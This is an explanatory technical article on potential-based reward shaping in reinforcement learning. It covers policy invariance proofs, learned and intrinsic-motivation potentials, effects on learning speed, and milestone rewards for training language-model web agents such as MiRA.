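The 2015 experiments used only helpful advice, so they didn't test whether bad advice could change the final policy. Still, direct advice made the agent loop on the same grid, so the learned potential had presumably not settled within those 100 episodes.

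### A replacement that removes the advice

Adding Φₜ restores the guarantee but defeats the method's purpose, because even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice.

The first update shows why. Suppose both tables start at zero, and the agent takes an action for which the expert gives 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the action's potential falls to −0.5. The shaping reward for that step used the old potential, so it is zero, and the Q-value doesn't change. The action's corrected value is now −0.5, so after following good advice, the agent prefers an untried action, whose corrected value is still 0.

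Behboudian and colleagues therefore leave the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns ordinary Q-values from the task reward and a separate Φ from the reversed advice. It chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Because Φ has the opposite sign to the advice, subtracting Φ favours recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. From then on, the agent learns as usual and can converge to the optimal policy.

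An agent using PIES learned faster than one without advice on both the large grid and the pole-balancing task. But the best setting of C on the small grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, and a designer may not know beforehand which kind they have.

### Bonuses that depend on the agent's history

Many exploration methods give an agent a bonus for novelty, known as intrinsic motivation. The bonus may depend on everything the agent has seen during training, so a potential on the current state can't reproduce it. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) let the potential depend on any variables at all. In an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards from step t onward add up to

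γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

Their boundary condition is that, for every step t, the expected value of this expression must not depend on the action at step t. An ordinary state potential with a terminal value of zero meets this condition. Both terms may also depend on the action, as long as the two effects cancel.

This freedom makes it possible to convert existing bonuses into shaping rewards that preserve the optimal policy. The agent receives each bonus as usual until the last step, when the program subtracts all the earlier ones, each scaled up to undo the discounting since it was received. If the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode and γ = 0.9, the program subtracts 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35, on the last step. Discounted to the start, that is 1.9, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses and cancels them. The optimal policy is guaranteed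 to be preserved only if no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later.

A large deduction at the end can teach the agent that late states are bad. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final adjustment is zero on average. Forbes and colleagues compared both versions on a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The bonus for visiting a state was a number α divided by the number of visits in that episode. The table gives the training steps before the agent learned the task and, in brackets, the average length of its episodes afterwards:

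| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million (35.9) | Did not learn |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million (37.3) | 6.07 million (62.0) |
| Subtracted at the end | 2.29 million (37.1) | Did not learn |
| Subtracted at the end, normalised | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.26 million (51.2) |

The normalised version was clearly better with the larger bonus, which changes the optimal policy more often. With the smaller bonus, the ordinary version was faster but led to slightly longer routes.

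This method can require very large deductions in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode leads to a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalises the method so that the program can subtract each bonus earlier, for instance after a fixed delay. It also proves that every valid schedule of this kind is equivalent to some potential-based reward.

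In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. Agents with end-of-episode subtraction never scored. The best delay was a single step, which leaves little of the bonus, and agents using it still did worse than agents with an ordinary novelty bonus. A version of PIES began well but got worse as its bonus approached zero halfway through training.

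### Changing the bonus only when it matters

The 2025 paper proposes action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which is not potential-based. The agent's critic estimates the returns from the task and from the bonuses separately. ADOPS changes a bonus only if the bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as the current policy, or make a good action look worse.

Suppose the current policy is worth 10 in some state, another action is worth 9, and neither leads to later bonuses. If the other action earns a bonus of 0.5, the program doesn't change it, because 9.5 is still less than 10. If the bonus is 3, the program cuts it to just under 1. The agent can keep different amounts of bonus for different actions, which potential-based shaping on states doesn't allow.

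ADOPS doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, because it uses value estimates for the specific task. Its proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. Early in training, if the critic hasn't yet been trained on any reward, its estimates contain no differences between actions for ADOPS to preserve.

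For that reason, Forbes and colleagues also tried a version that introduces the correction gradually. Across 20 runs, its final scores were significantly higher than those with the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038). The basic version also had a higher average than the ordinary bonus.

### Potentials on what the agent knows

A potential can also measure what the agent has learned. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) include the agent's entire history h in the state and use

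F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

A potential can count the different states the agent has visited since training began, without resetting between episodes. This encourages the agent to explore.

They prove that any potential of this form preserves the optimal learning algorithm for a range of tasks, which matters when a designer is training an agent to learn. For an agent learning a policy for one task, they also require that the potential never falls and that it has an upper limit. A potential that starts at 0 and cannot exceed 100 can rise by only 100 points over the whole of training, so eventually the agent can gain almost nothing more from raising it. Without a limit, an agent could keep raising the potential instead of doing the task, for example by watching a television that changes channels at random.

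A fixed potential on beliefs, such as the average potential in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, is simpler. It is ordinary shaping on a larger state that includes the belief, as with a potential that depends on the current subgoal, where the larger state includes the subgoal.

The table compares the main types. Those that pay shaping rewards in episodes also need the correct treatment of the last step.

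| Potential or method | Does it preserve the optimal policy? | Is there an equivalent initialisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on states | Yes | Yes, Φ(s) |
| Look-ahead advice | Yes, if the agent adds Φ(s, a) back when choosing | Yes, Φ(s, a) |
| Look-back advice | Yes, if the state includes the previous state and action | Yes, on the larger state |
| Changing over time | Yes, if each arrival potential is reused on departure and the state includes what the potential depends on | No |
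| Learned from advice, 2015 version | No | No |
| Learned from advice, corrected | Yes, if the agent adds the current Φₜ(s, a) back | No |
| PIES | Yes, once the weight on the advice reaches zero | No |
| Bonuses subtracted later in the episode | Yes, if no bonus depends on later actions | No, the potential depends on future bonuses |
| ADOPS | Yes, with accurate values and convergence to a stable policy | No |
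| Fixed, on beliefs | Yes, if the state includes the belief | Yes, on the larger state |
| On the agent's whole history, for one task | Yes, at convergence, if the potential is bounded and never falls | Only with separate entries for every history |

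## Does shaping make learning faster?

Shaping can make learning faster or slower, depending on the potential Φ, the agent's starting values and the task's own reward. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover learning speed, because it compares the true values of policies, which don't depend on how long an agent takes to find them. Wiewiora's equivalence shows that a tabular agent with shaping learns exactly as fast as one that starts with Φ in its table, so shaping helps if Φ improves on the agent's original starting values.

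Differences in starting values between states can steer the agent toward the goal or away from it. The overall level of those values can make untried actions look better or worse than the ones the agent has tried.

### Starting too low

Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, analyzed how long an agent takes to reach a goal it knows nothing about. Wiewiora cites their results that this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting Q-values are below the optimal ones, but grows only polynomially if the starting values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

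The exponential case arises if we change the corridor so that a step left from any square sends the agent back to square 1. Suppose reaching G earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the table starts with all zeros. Until the agent first reaches G, every error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the table never changes and the agent chooses at random. To reach G, it must step right from every square without once stepping left. This takes 2,046 steps on average with 10 squares and 2,097,150 with 20.

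Starting lower is worse. If every entry starts at −1, the first action the agent tries has an error of 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, so its entry rises above the untried one. A greedy agent that first steps left in square 1 will therefore keep walking into the wall. If every entry starts at 1, the error is −0.1, so the entry falls and the agent tries the other action next.

Earlier researchers had concluded that simple Q-learning needed exponential time for such tasks without additions to the algorithm. Koenig and Simmons proved that changing the starting values or penalizing each step is enough to avoid this. With a penalty of 1 per step, starting values of zero are already optimistic because every true value is negative.

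Koenig and Simmons give the bound for that case in *Exploration with and without a Map*. In a deterministic task with n states, where the agent can get from any state to any other, zero-initialised Q-learning reaches a goal in at most O(n³) steps. Doubling the number of states multiplies this bound by about 8, whereas going from 10 to 20 squares in the altered corridor makes the random search about 1,000 times as long.

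They also describe a task in which any agent that doesn't know the effects of its actions can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. So the worst-case number of steps for such an agent must grow at least as fast as n³. An agent that builds a map can still do better on particular tasks. In one family of tasks, it needs only O(n²) steps, while Q-learning can need O(n³).

### A constant potential is a charge per step

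As an earlier example showed, a step penalty and an optimistic table are two forms of the same change. If every non-terminal state has the potential c, the shaping reward for a step between them is

γc − c = −(1 − γ)c

If the potential is zero at terminal states, this constant can't change the optimal policy, but it can affect whether a good potential helps. Suppose the original corridor has no step penalty and the potential is minus the distance to G, so that squares 1 to 4 have −4, −3, −2 and −1. From square 1, a step right earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3. A step left hits the wall and earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4. If a greedy agent with a table of zeros tries left first, its entry for left rises above zero, and it never tries right.

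Adding 4 to every square gives potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and lowers the reward by 0.4 on each step that doesn't end the episode. Moving right then earns 0.9, and moving into the wall earns 0. An agent that tries moving right first repeats it, while one that tries the wall first has no reason to prefer the wall. Both the original and the shifted potentials describe the distance to the goal perfectly.

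### The experiments of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping on an n × n grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. As Klassen presents the experiment, each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Every step cost 1, and there was no discounting. An attempt to move toward the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, which suggests the potential

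Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. They compared Φ₀ with half of Φ₀ and with no shaping. The agent without shaping learned most slowly, the one with half the potential came next, and the one with the full potential was fastest.

The average reward for a single attempt away from the edges of the grid helps to explain that order:

| Potential | Attempt to move toward the goal | Attempt to move away |
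|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the learner can't tell the two attempts apart until information from the goal has spread back through the table. Shaping with half the potential ranks them correctly from the start, even though its estimate of the remaining distance is off by half.

We would expect the same order from the starting values. On a 10 × 10 grid, the corners are 18 steps apart, and Φ₀ is −22.5 at the start. An unshaped agent that starts with zeros is far too optimistic there and has to try many poor routes before its estimates come down. Shaping with half of Φ₀ is equivalent to starting at −11.25, and shaping with the full potential is equivalent to starting near the true value. Optimism protects an agent from missing the goal, but more than necessary slows learning.

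In the second experiment, the agent had to collect four flags in order. Again, it learned faster with a potential that counted the collected flags than with no shaping, and faster still with a finer potential that also changed between flags. Both experiments used small tasks whose distances the designers could estimate well, so the results are evidence about good potentials and may not apply to average ones.

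### Optimism with a ceiling

Some algorithms, such as R-max, build optimism into their planning. R-max learns a model of the task and assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward. The agent then either does nearly as well as possible or tries something unfamiliar, and with high probability it makes at most a polynomial number of poor decisions.

Wiewiora's equivalence for Q-learning doesn't carry over directly to model-based agents, because they solve their model afresh and the starting values of that calculation don't affect the result. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) redefined shaping for these agents. A potential can still affect learning through the value the agent assumes for unfamiliar actions. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so assuming a shaped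 value of 0 for an unfamiliar action is the same as assuming an unshaped value of Φ(s).

Shaping preserves this optimism only if Φ(s) is at least the true value V\*(s) in every state. Such a potential is called admissible, a term from heuristic search. A designer can often get one by ignoring something that makes the task harder. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, ignoring the step penalty gives potentials of 72.9, 81, 90 and 100 for the four squares. The true values are 70.19, 79.1, 89 and 100.

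Suppose the wall on the left is missing and more squares stretch away from the goal. The agent knows the route right to the goal but hasn't tried any action in the first new square. If it assumes a value of 100 for anything unfamiliar, stepping left from square 1 looks worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, so it steps left to explore. If it instead uses the potential, which gives the new square a value of 65.61, stepping left looks worth about 58, and the agent correctly goes right.

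An inadmissible potential, which underestimates the value of some routes, can keep an agent from ever finding the optimal policy. If an unfamiliar route is worth 89 but the potential puts it at 50, an agent that already knows a way to earn 60 has no reason to try it. The optimal policy itself is unchanged, as the 1999 theorem guarantees.

### A limit of a factor of two

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, measured how much shaping can change the difficulty of a task for another optimistic algorithm, UCRL2. The tasks never end, rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and the agent tries to maximise its average reward without discounting. The cost of each step is r_max minus the reward received. Each ordered pair of states has a minimum expected total cost of getting from the first to the second. The maximum expected hitting cost, κ, is the largest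 of these minimums.

This number appears in a bound on regret, which is the reward the agent misses while it is learning. With S states, A actions and T steps, the regret is at most

34 · max(1, κ) · S · √(A T log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Shaping can change κ, but Dai and Walter prove that it can at most halve or double it, provided that κ is finite and the best average reward is below r_max.

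Suppose getting from s to s′ costs 10 and getting back costs 2. Raising the potential of s′ by 4 relative to s makes each trip cost 6. The round trip still costs 12, because shaping rewards around a loop add up to zero, so at least one direction must cost 6 or more. In general, the return trip can't have a negative cost, so the round trip costs at least as much as the original outward trip, and one direction must still cost at least half that much after shaping. Shaping therefore can't bring κ below half its original value. It also can't more than double κ, because neither direction can cost more than the whole round trip, which costs at most twice the original κ.

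A factor of two is small compared with the exponential difference that Koenig and Simmons found, but UCRL2 already explores optimistically, so bad starting values can't trap it. The limit also applies to an upper bound on regret, and the regret itself may change by more or less. A related bound on the number of samples grows roughly with κ², so halving κ divides this bound by about four.

The result also depends on the shaped rewards staying between 0 and r_max, which excludes many potentials. Dai and Walter point out that a designer who picks a potential without knowing the task can't be sure of meeting this condition.

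### How far ahead the agent has to look

An agent learns quickly if it can tell soon after an action whether the action was good. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) calls the number of steps this takes the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if an action that is nearly the best over the next H steps is also nearly the best in the long run. More exactly, a loss of at most ε over H steps must imply a total loss of at most 2ε, with the permitted chance of error also doubling from δ to 2δ.

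Without shaping, the horizon from square 1 of the corridor is four steps, because every choice earns −1 per step over any shorter stretch. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ = 0.9, a step right from square 1 earns 1.7 and walking into the wall earns −1, so the horizon is one step. It is also one step from the other squares.

Laud uses this quantity to bound learning time. The simplest version of the algorithm takes one state at a time, samples every H-step policy from it, fixes the best first action and moves on. In a deterministic task with four actions, there are 4 sequences to try if H is 1, but 1,048,576 if H is 10. The agent needs to do this only for the states that a near-optimal policy visits. Learning time therefore depends on the number of states within H steps of those states, not on the size of the whole state space.

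The ideal shaping reward in this analysis is the "opportunity value", the difference in value between the state the agent reaches and the one it leaves. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = V\*, and it shortens the reward horizon to one step. The corridor shows that a much rougher potential can do the same if it ranks the actions correctly. Laud's experiments, on a grid with random slips and a two-legged walking machine, confirmed that a shorter reward horizon leads to faster learning.

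If looking one step ahead is enough, the agent hardly needs to plan. Jeon, Heim and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that a well-chosen potential allows learning with a much lower discount factor. They describe a 2022 robotics study in which Westenbroek and colleagues used a discount factor of zero directly on hardware, but had to raise it when their value estimate was too inaccurate.

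An agent with a discount factor of zero takes the action with the highest r + γΦ(s′), where γ is the original task's discount factor, so Φ only has to be accurate enough to rank the best action first. If Φ is within e of V\* everywhere, the error in comparing two actions is at most 2γe, and the total loss is at most 2γe/(1 − γ). In the corridor, the smallest gap between the values of moving right and moving left is 8.02, so any potential within about 4.4 points of V\* sends the agent right from every square.

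The shortcut loses policy invariance because the shaping reward and the learner use different discount factors. With the backward potential of 90, 60, 30 and 0, an ordinary agent eventually learns to go right from square 2, but one with a discount factor of zero keeps going left.

### Fitting the potential to the starting values

Müller and Kudenko ask what happens at the very first update. Suppose every entry in the table starts at Q₀, and let r be the task reward for an ordinary step. The agent's first experience of an action raises its entry if

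r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

and lowers it if the left side is smaller. A designer wants steps to a higher potential to raise their entries and steps to a lower potential to lower them. Staying at the same potential shouldn't raise an entry either, or the agent may stick to an action that gets it nowhere, like the one at the wall.

Even V\* can fail this test. Müller and Kudenko used it as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid where only the goal was rewarded. Agents that started at 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. Those that started at zero soon found good routes but took much longer to settle. A start slightly below zero worked best. (The paper prints this value as 0.01 but calls it pessimistic, so it is presumably −0.01.)

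A starting value of −1 is too low because the rewards are so small. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the goal is worth 1. The starting corner is 48 steps from the goal, so its optimal value is 0.95⁴⁷, or about 0.09. With V\* as the potential, the best action earns 0 and walking into a wall earns −0.05 × 0.09, or about −0.0045. If the table starts at −1, the threshold is −0.05. Both rewards are above it, so the agent sticks to whichever action it tried first. Any starting value between −0.09 and 0 would put the threshold between the two rewards.

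### Shifting works better than scaling

Making the potential larger seems an obvious way to overcome a bad starting table, but the end of the episode limits how large it can be. The step into the goal should raise its entry, and a step into any other terminal state should lower it. With a goal reward of r_g, this gives

r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_g − (1 − γ)Q₀

for the states next to the end. If the goal is worth 1, other steps are worth 0 and the table starts at zero, the potential has to lie between 0 and 1. With a potential of 5 next to the goal, the agent's first arrival would earn 1 − 5 = −4, which would put it off the best action it has found. If the task pays the same for every step, including the last, no potential satisfies both conditions.

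Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1),  with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

This adds b to every reward before the last step, which cancels both the step reward and the effect of Q₀. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shifted agent behaves like one without shaping whose table starts at

Q₀ + Φ_b(s) = r/(1 − γ) + Φ(s)

Q₀ no longer appears in the expression. The first term is the return from receiving r forever, so in a task with a step penalty, the agent's initial value estimates equal the return from never finishing plus the potential's contribution.

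This is nearly the opposite of Koenig and Simmons's advice. A pessimistic start lets the agent commit to the first action that raises the potential, which is fast if the potential is right. But where the potential is zero throughout, the first updates are all zero, and the agent moves at random, like the one in the altered corridor. An optimistic start is slower but doesn't depend on prior knowledge of the task.

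Müller and Kudenko tested the shift on a grid with γ = 0.95, a limit of 250 steps per episode and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. In one version only the goal was rewarded, with 1 point, and in the other every step cost 1. These are the values of b that their formula recommends:

| Starting value Q₀ | Reward only at the goal | Penalty of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
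| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

When the only reward was at the goal, agents converged to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting value. With the step penalty, again only the matching b led to quick convergence, but for each setting, some of the five runs converged very quickly and others did not converge at all.

The failures came from the last step of an episode. With b = 1, the constant is −20, so the agent earns an extra 20 points when an episode ends and the potential returns to zero. The program also set the potential to zero when time ran out, and some agents kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had stopped. A learner that keeps the ordinary potential at the time limit and bootstraps past it would not receive those 20 points, so some of the failures may be due to how the program handled the time limit rather than to the shift.

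### When small improvements cost the agent

A potential that changes smoothly causes another difficulty. If the potential is positive and rises by δ, the shaping reward is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative whenever

δ < (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ

With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, the agent is penalized for any increase in potential smaller than about 0.51. With a potential of −50, it is rewarded for any decrease smaller than about 0.51. Müller and Kudenko conclude that no continuous potential can give every small change the correct sign. They write that positive potentials mislead most where the potential is low, as at the beginning of an episode, but their own inequality implies that they mislead most where it is high, because the threshold grows with Φ(s).

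Their remedy is an exponential potential, B^Φ(s), with B greater than 1. An improvement of δ in Φ then earns a positive shaping reward if γB^δ is more than 1, whatever the current potential. They used B = 32. With γ = 0.95, an improvement must exceed about 0.015 to earn a positive shaping reward. On a 25 × 25 grid with distances scaled to run from 0 to 1, each step toward the goal improves Φ by 1/48, or about 0.021, which is enough. With B = 10, the threshold would be about 0.022, and no single step would be enough. The condition applies only if the step reward and the starting values already cancel, as they do after the shift.

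### Neural networks

Optimistic exploration depends on untried actions keeping their starting values, but in a neural network, updating one action's value also changes the values of others. Suppose two actions start at 0 and the agent tries the first, with an error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.5. In a table, the values become −0.5 and 0. In a network where half of the change carries over to the second action, they become −0.5 and −0.25, so the incentive to try the second action is half as large.

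Since these starting values don't last, Müller and Kudenko chose b to offset only the step reward when they trained deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network. They used two standard tasks, with ten training runs per setting:

- In Cart Pole, the agent receives 1 point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to upright. With b at or below zero, the agents reliably learned faster than without shaping and reached a better policy. With b above zero, they hardly learned to balance at all.
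- In Mountain Car, the agent pays 1 point per step until an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down whenever it turns to gain momentum. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, the recommended value, gave the best policies.

These results fit the theory, but the shaping reward on the last step could also explain them. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 corresponds to a constant potential of −100, so the agent receives an extra 100 points when the episode terminates. This rewards dropping the pole in Cart Pole and reaching the top in Mountain Car. A negative b penalizes termination instead. In tasks like these, the value of b that offsets the step reward also rewards success or penalizes failure at the end, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

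### A running robot

In 2023, Jeon and colleagues compared shaping methods on a much larger problem, teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. The network controlled ten leg joints. All agents received the same basic rewards, mainly for matching the commands. One group received only these. A second group was also rewarded at every step for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and holding the legs symmetrically. A third group instead received the change in those three rewards, as potential-based shaping. Each method had ten runs, each training 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

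All three groups learned to run within about half an hour of computing time. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and ended with slightly higher basic rewards, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. The groups differed more in consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946 for potential-based shaping, 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for neither.

The gain was probably small in part because the basic rewards already gave feedback at every step. A potential can add much more in grid worlds that give a reward only at the goal.

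The main advantage of potential-based shaping was that the designer didn't have to choose the weights carefully. It gave similar results when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With large direct rewards, the robots sacrificed running to collect them, especially the reward for staying upright, since a running body leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct rewards kept the average height at 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres for the potential-based group.

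Jeon and colleagues found that the discounted form made learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. Because the learner still used a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping wasn't strictly policy-invariant. The instability may have been due to the discounted form penalizing small improvements, since a robot that acts 100 times a second changes very little in one step. The three potentials could add up to at most 6, and near that maximum the discounted form would have penalized any improvement below about 0.06.

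Leaving out the discount barely changed the objective. It adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to each step, which is at most 0.06 at the tuned weights, while the rewards for matching the commands could reach 15. At ten times its tuned weight, the potential for staying upright would add only 0.1 per step. The corresponding direct reward could reach 50, more than three times the maximum for matching the commands.

Newer tests, such as those by Khabibullaev and Dandekar and by Serris and colleagues (both 2026), have been less favourable to shaping. Both used negative potentials that rose to zero when an episode ended, so failing brought an immediate reward. The humanoid's potentials were positive, and the task deducted 100 points for falling over, so falling brought no such reward.

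## What do milestone rewards do when language-model agents are trained?

Several research groups have raised the success rates of language-model agents by rewarding milestones, but the rewards they used don't meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem. Exact potential-based rewards might have helped much less, because the usual training methods for language models already subtract something similar to the potential from the return, or cancel the potential when they compare attempts.

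A language-model agent reads a task, such as "Tell me the status of my latest order", and navigates web pages or phone screens by writing one action at a time. It usually has no table of Q-values. Researchers often train it with policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high returns.

### A potential becomes a baseline

The simplest policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters after each step by an amount proportional to

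G_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

Here G_t is the discounted return from step t onward, and the second factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If terminal states have zero potential, the shaping rewards from step t onward add up to −Φ(s_t). Exact shaping therefore replaces G_t with G_t − Φ(s_t).

This doesn't change the average update. The agent chooses each action with probability π(a | s), so the extra term averages to

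−Φ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = −Φ(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A quantity that depends on the state but not on the action, and that the learner subtracts from the return, is known as a baseline. It affects only how noisy the updates are.

Suppose an agent has two actions, chooses each half the time, and earns 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Its policy has one parameter, which makes the first action more likely as it rises. The update is half the return after the first action and minus half the return after the second:

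| Potential of the state | Update after the first action | Update after the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

A potential of 0.5, the true value of the state, removes all the noise. With a potential of 5, the agent learns the same thing on average but needs far more attempts.

Many programs use a critic to learn a baseline V(s). If the critic learns from the shaped rewards, its estimates settle at V(s) − Φ(s), and the actor's update uses G_t − Φ(s_t) − [V(s_t) − Φ(s_t)] = G_t − V(s_t). The potentials cancel, so shaping no longer has any effect. It can help or hurt only while the critic is still inaccurate, much as initial Q-values affect a Q-learning agent.

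### Shaping inside the advantage estimate

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2016, combines the critic's estimates with the rewards that follow:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the estimate counts rewards before relying on the critic. The first formula is the task reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with V as the potential. A program that uses GAE therefore already shapes the reward with its own value estimates.

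If the designer adds shaping rewards with another potential, Φ, the error becomes

r_t + γ[V(s_{t+1}) + Φ(s_{t+1})] − [V(s_t) + Φ(s_t)]

which is the error of an unshaped agent whose critic starts Φ higher. This is the policy-gradient counterpart of Wiewiora's equivalence. Over the whole estimate, Φ contributes

−Φ(s_t) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s_{t+1}) + γλΦ(s_{t+2}) + …]

With λ = 1, only the baseline is left. With a smaller λ, the bracketed term depends on the action, so the potential steers the policy toward high-potential states until the critic learns to subtract Φ. This steering is useful if the potential is good, and the critic eventually corrects the error if it isn't.

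### Comparing attempts at the same prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, does not need a critic. It samples several attempts at the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

All the attempts start from the same prompt, so they have the same starting potential, Φ(s₀). If the program adds up the rewards over each whole attempt, exact shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every total, and subtracting the mean total removes it. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the starting potential is 0.2. Shaping changes the totals to 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, but the successful attempt is still 0.75 above the mean and the others 0.25 below it.

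If all four attempts fail, all the totals are −0.2 and the agent learns nothing. A designer would most want shaping to help in this case. *IG-Search* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, also notes that rewards for whole attempts give almost no training signal when every attempt fails.

A plain bonus for each milestone would give an attempt that reached three milestones a higher score than one that reached none. Potential-based shaping doesn't allow this difference in total bonus, so a designer who scores whole attempts has to choose between telling failed attempts apart and guaranteeing that the rewards preserve the optimal policy.

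Milestone rewards can have more effect when training scores individual steps instead of whole attempts. If each step's score is the return that follows it, then under exact shaping a step in a failed attempt scores −Φ(s_t), so the agent learns more from failing in a promising state than in a hopeless one. *IG-Search* also scores individual steps, rewarding each search query for the information it adds. Its 3-billion-parameter model answered an average of 43.0% of questions exactly across seven benchmarks, 1.6 points more than the best method that rewarded whole attempts.

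### How MiRA rewards a web agent

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which contains the goal-conditioned proof discussed earlier, also presents a training method called MiRA. Wang and colleagues designed MiRA after finding that web agents often got stuck partway through a task and repeated the same actions.

MiRA first uses a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to divide each task into subgoals. The prompt printed in the paper specifies exactly four. For "Tell me the grand total of invoice 000000002", the subgoals are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details and identify the total.

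A checker then marks when the agent completed each subgoal in recorded attempts. MiRA turns these marks into a progress label for every step by drawing a straight line between them. In the paper's example, an agent completes three subgoals on steps 2, 4 and 6, but its attempt continues until step 9. The label rises from 0 to 1/3 by step 2 and to 2/3 by step 4. It then rises more slowly, reaching 1 at step 9 instead of step 6, so that the agent still gets a reward for its final actions.

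Wang and colleagues train a second language model, the potential critic, to predict these labels from the task, the current page and the agent's earlier actions. They use only successful attempts, and discard those that took 15 steps or more or repeated an action more than five times. If P(s) is the predicted progress, the agent's reward is

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)],  with α = 0.3

where r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. If the predictions matched the labels exactly, the agent in the example would earn 0.05 on each of its first four steps and 0.02 on each of the last five, or 0.3 in total.

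The main critic, V, learns only from whether attempts succeed. MiRA estimates the advantage of each action by mixing a one-step error with the return from the rest of the attempt:

A = λ[r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − λ)[G′ − V(s)]

where G′ is the discounted sum of the rewards r′ and γ = 0.9. It then adjusts the policy so that actions with a higher A become more likely. Training alternates between collecting new attempts and learning from them, and each round favours tasks similar to those the agent has failed.

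### Results on WebArena-Lite

WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. All the agents in this table started from the same 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations only | 30.9% |
| DigiRL | 33.3% |
| WebRL | 35.1% |
| MiRA without the potential critic | about 35% |
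| MiRA | 43.0% |

DigiRL and WebRL are earlier reinforcement-learning methods for agents. MiRA's lead over WebRL is about 13 tasks. The comparison without the potential critic, which averages three trials, is better evidence for the shaping reward because the rest of the method stayed the same.

MiRA's gains over WebRL varied by site. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, MiRA solved 56.7% of the tasks and WebRL solved 43.3%. On the map site, both solved 30.8%.

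The improvement may be slightly overstated because Wang and colleagues may have chosen α using the test tasks. They describe using held-out validation tasks from WebArena-Lite, but every success rate they report for the α search corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165.

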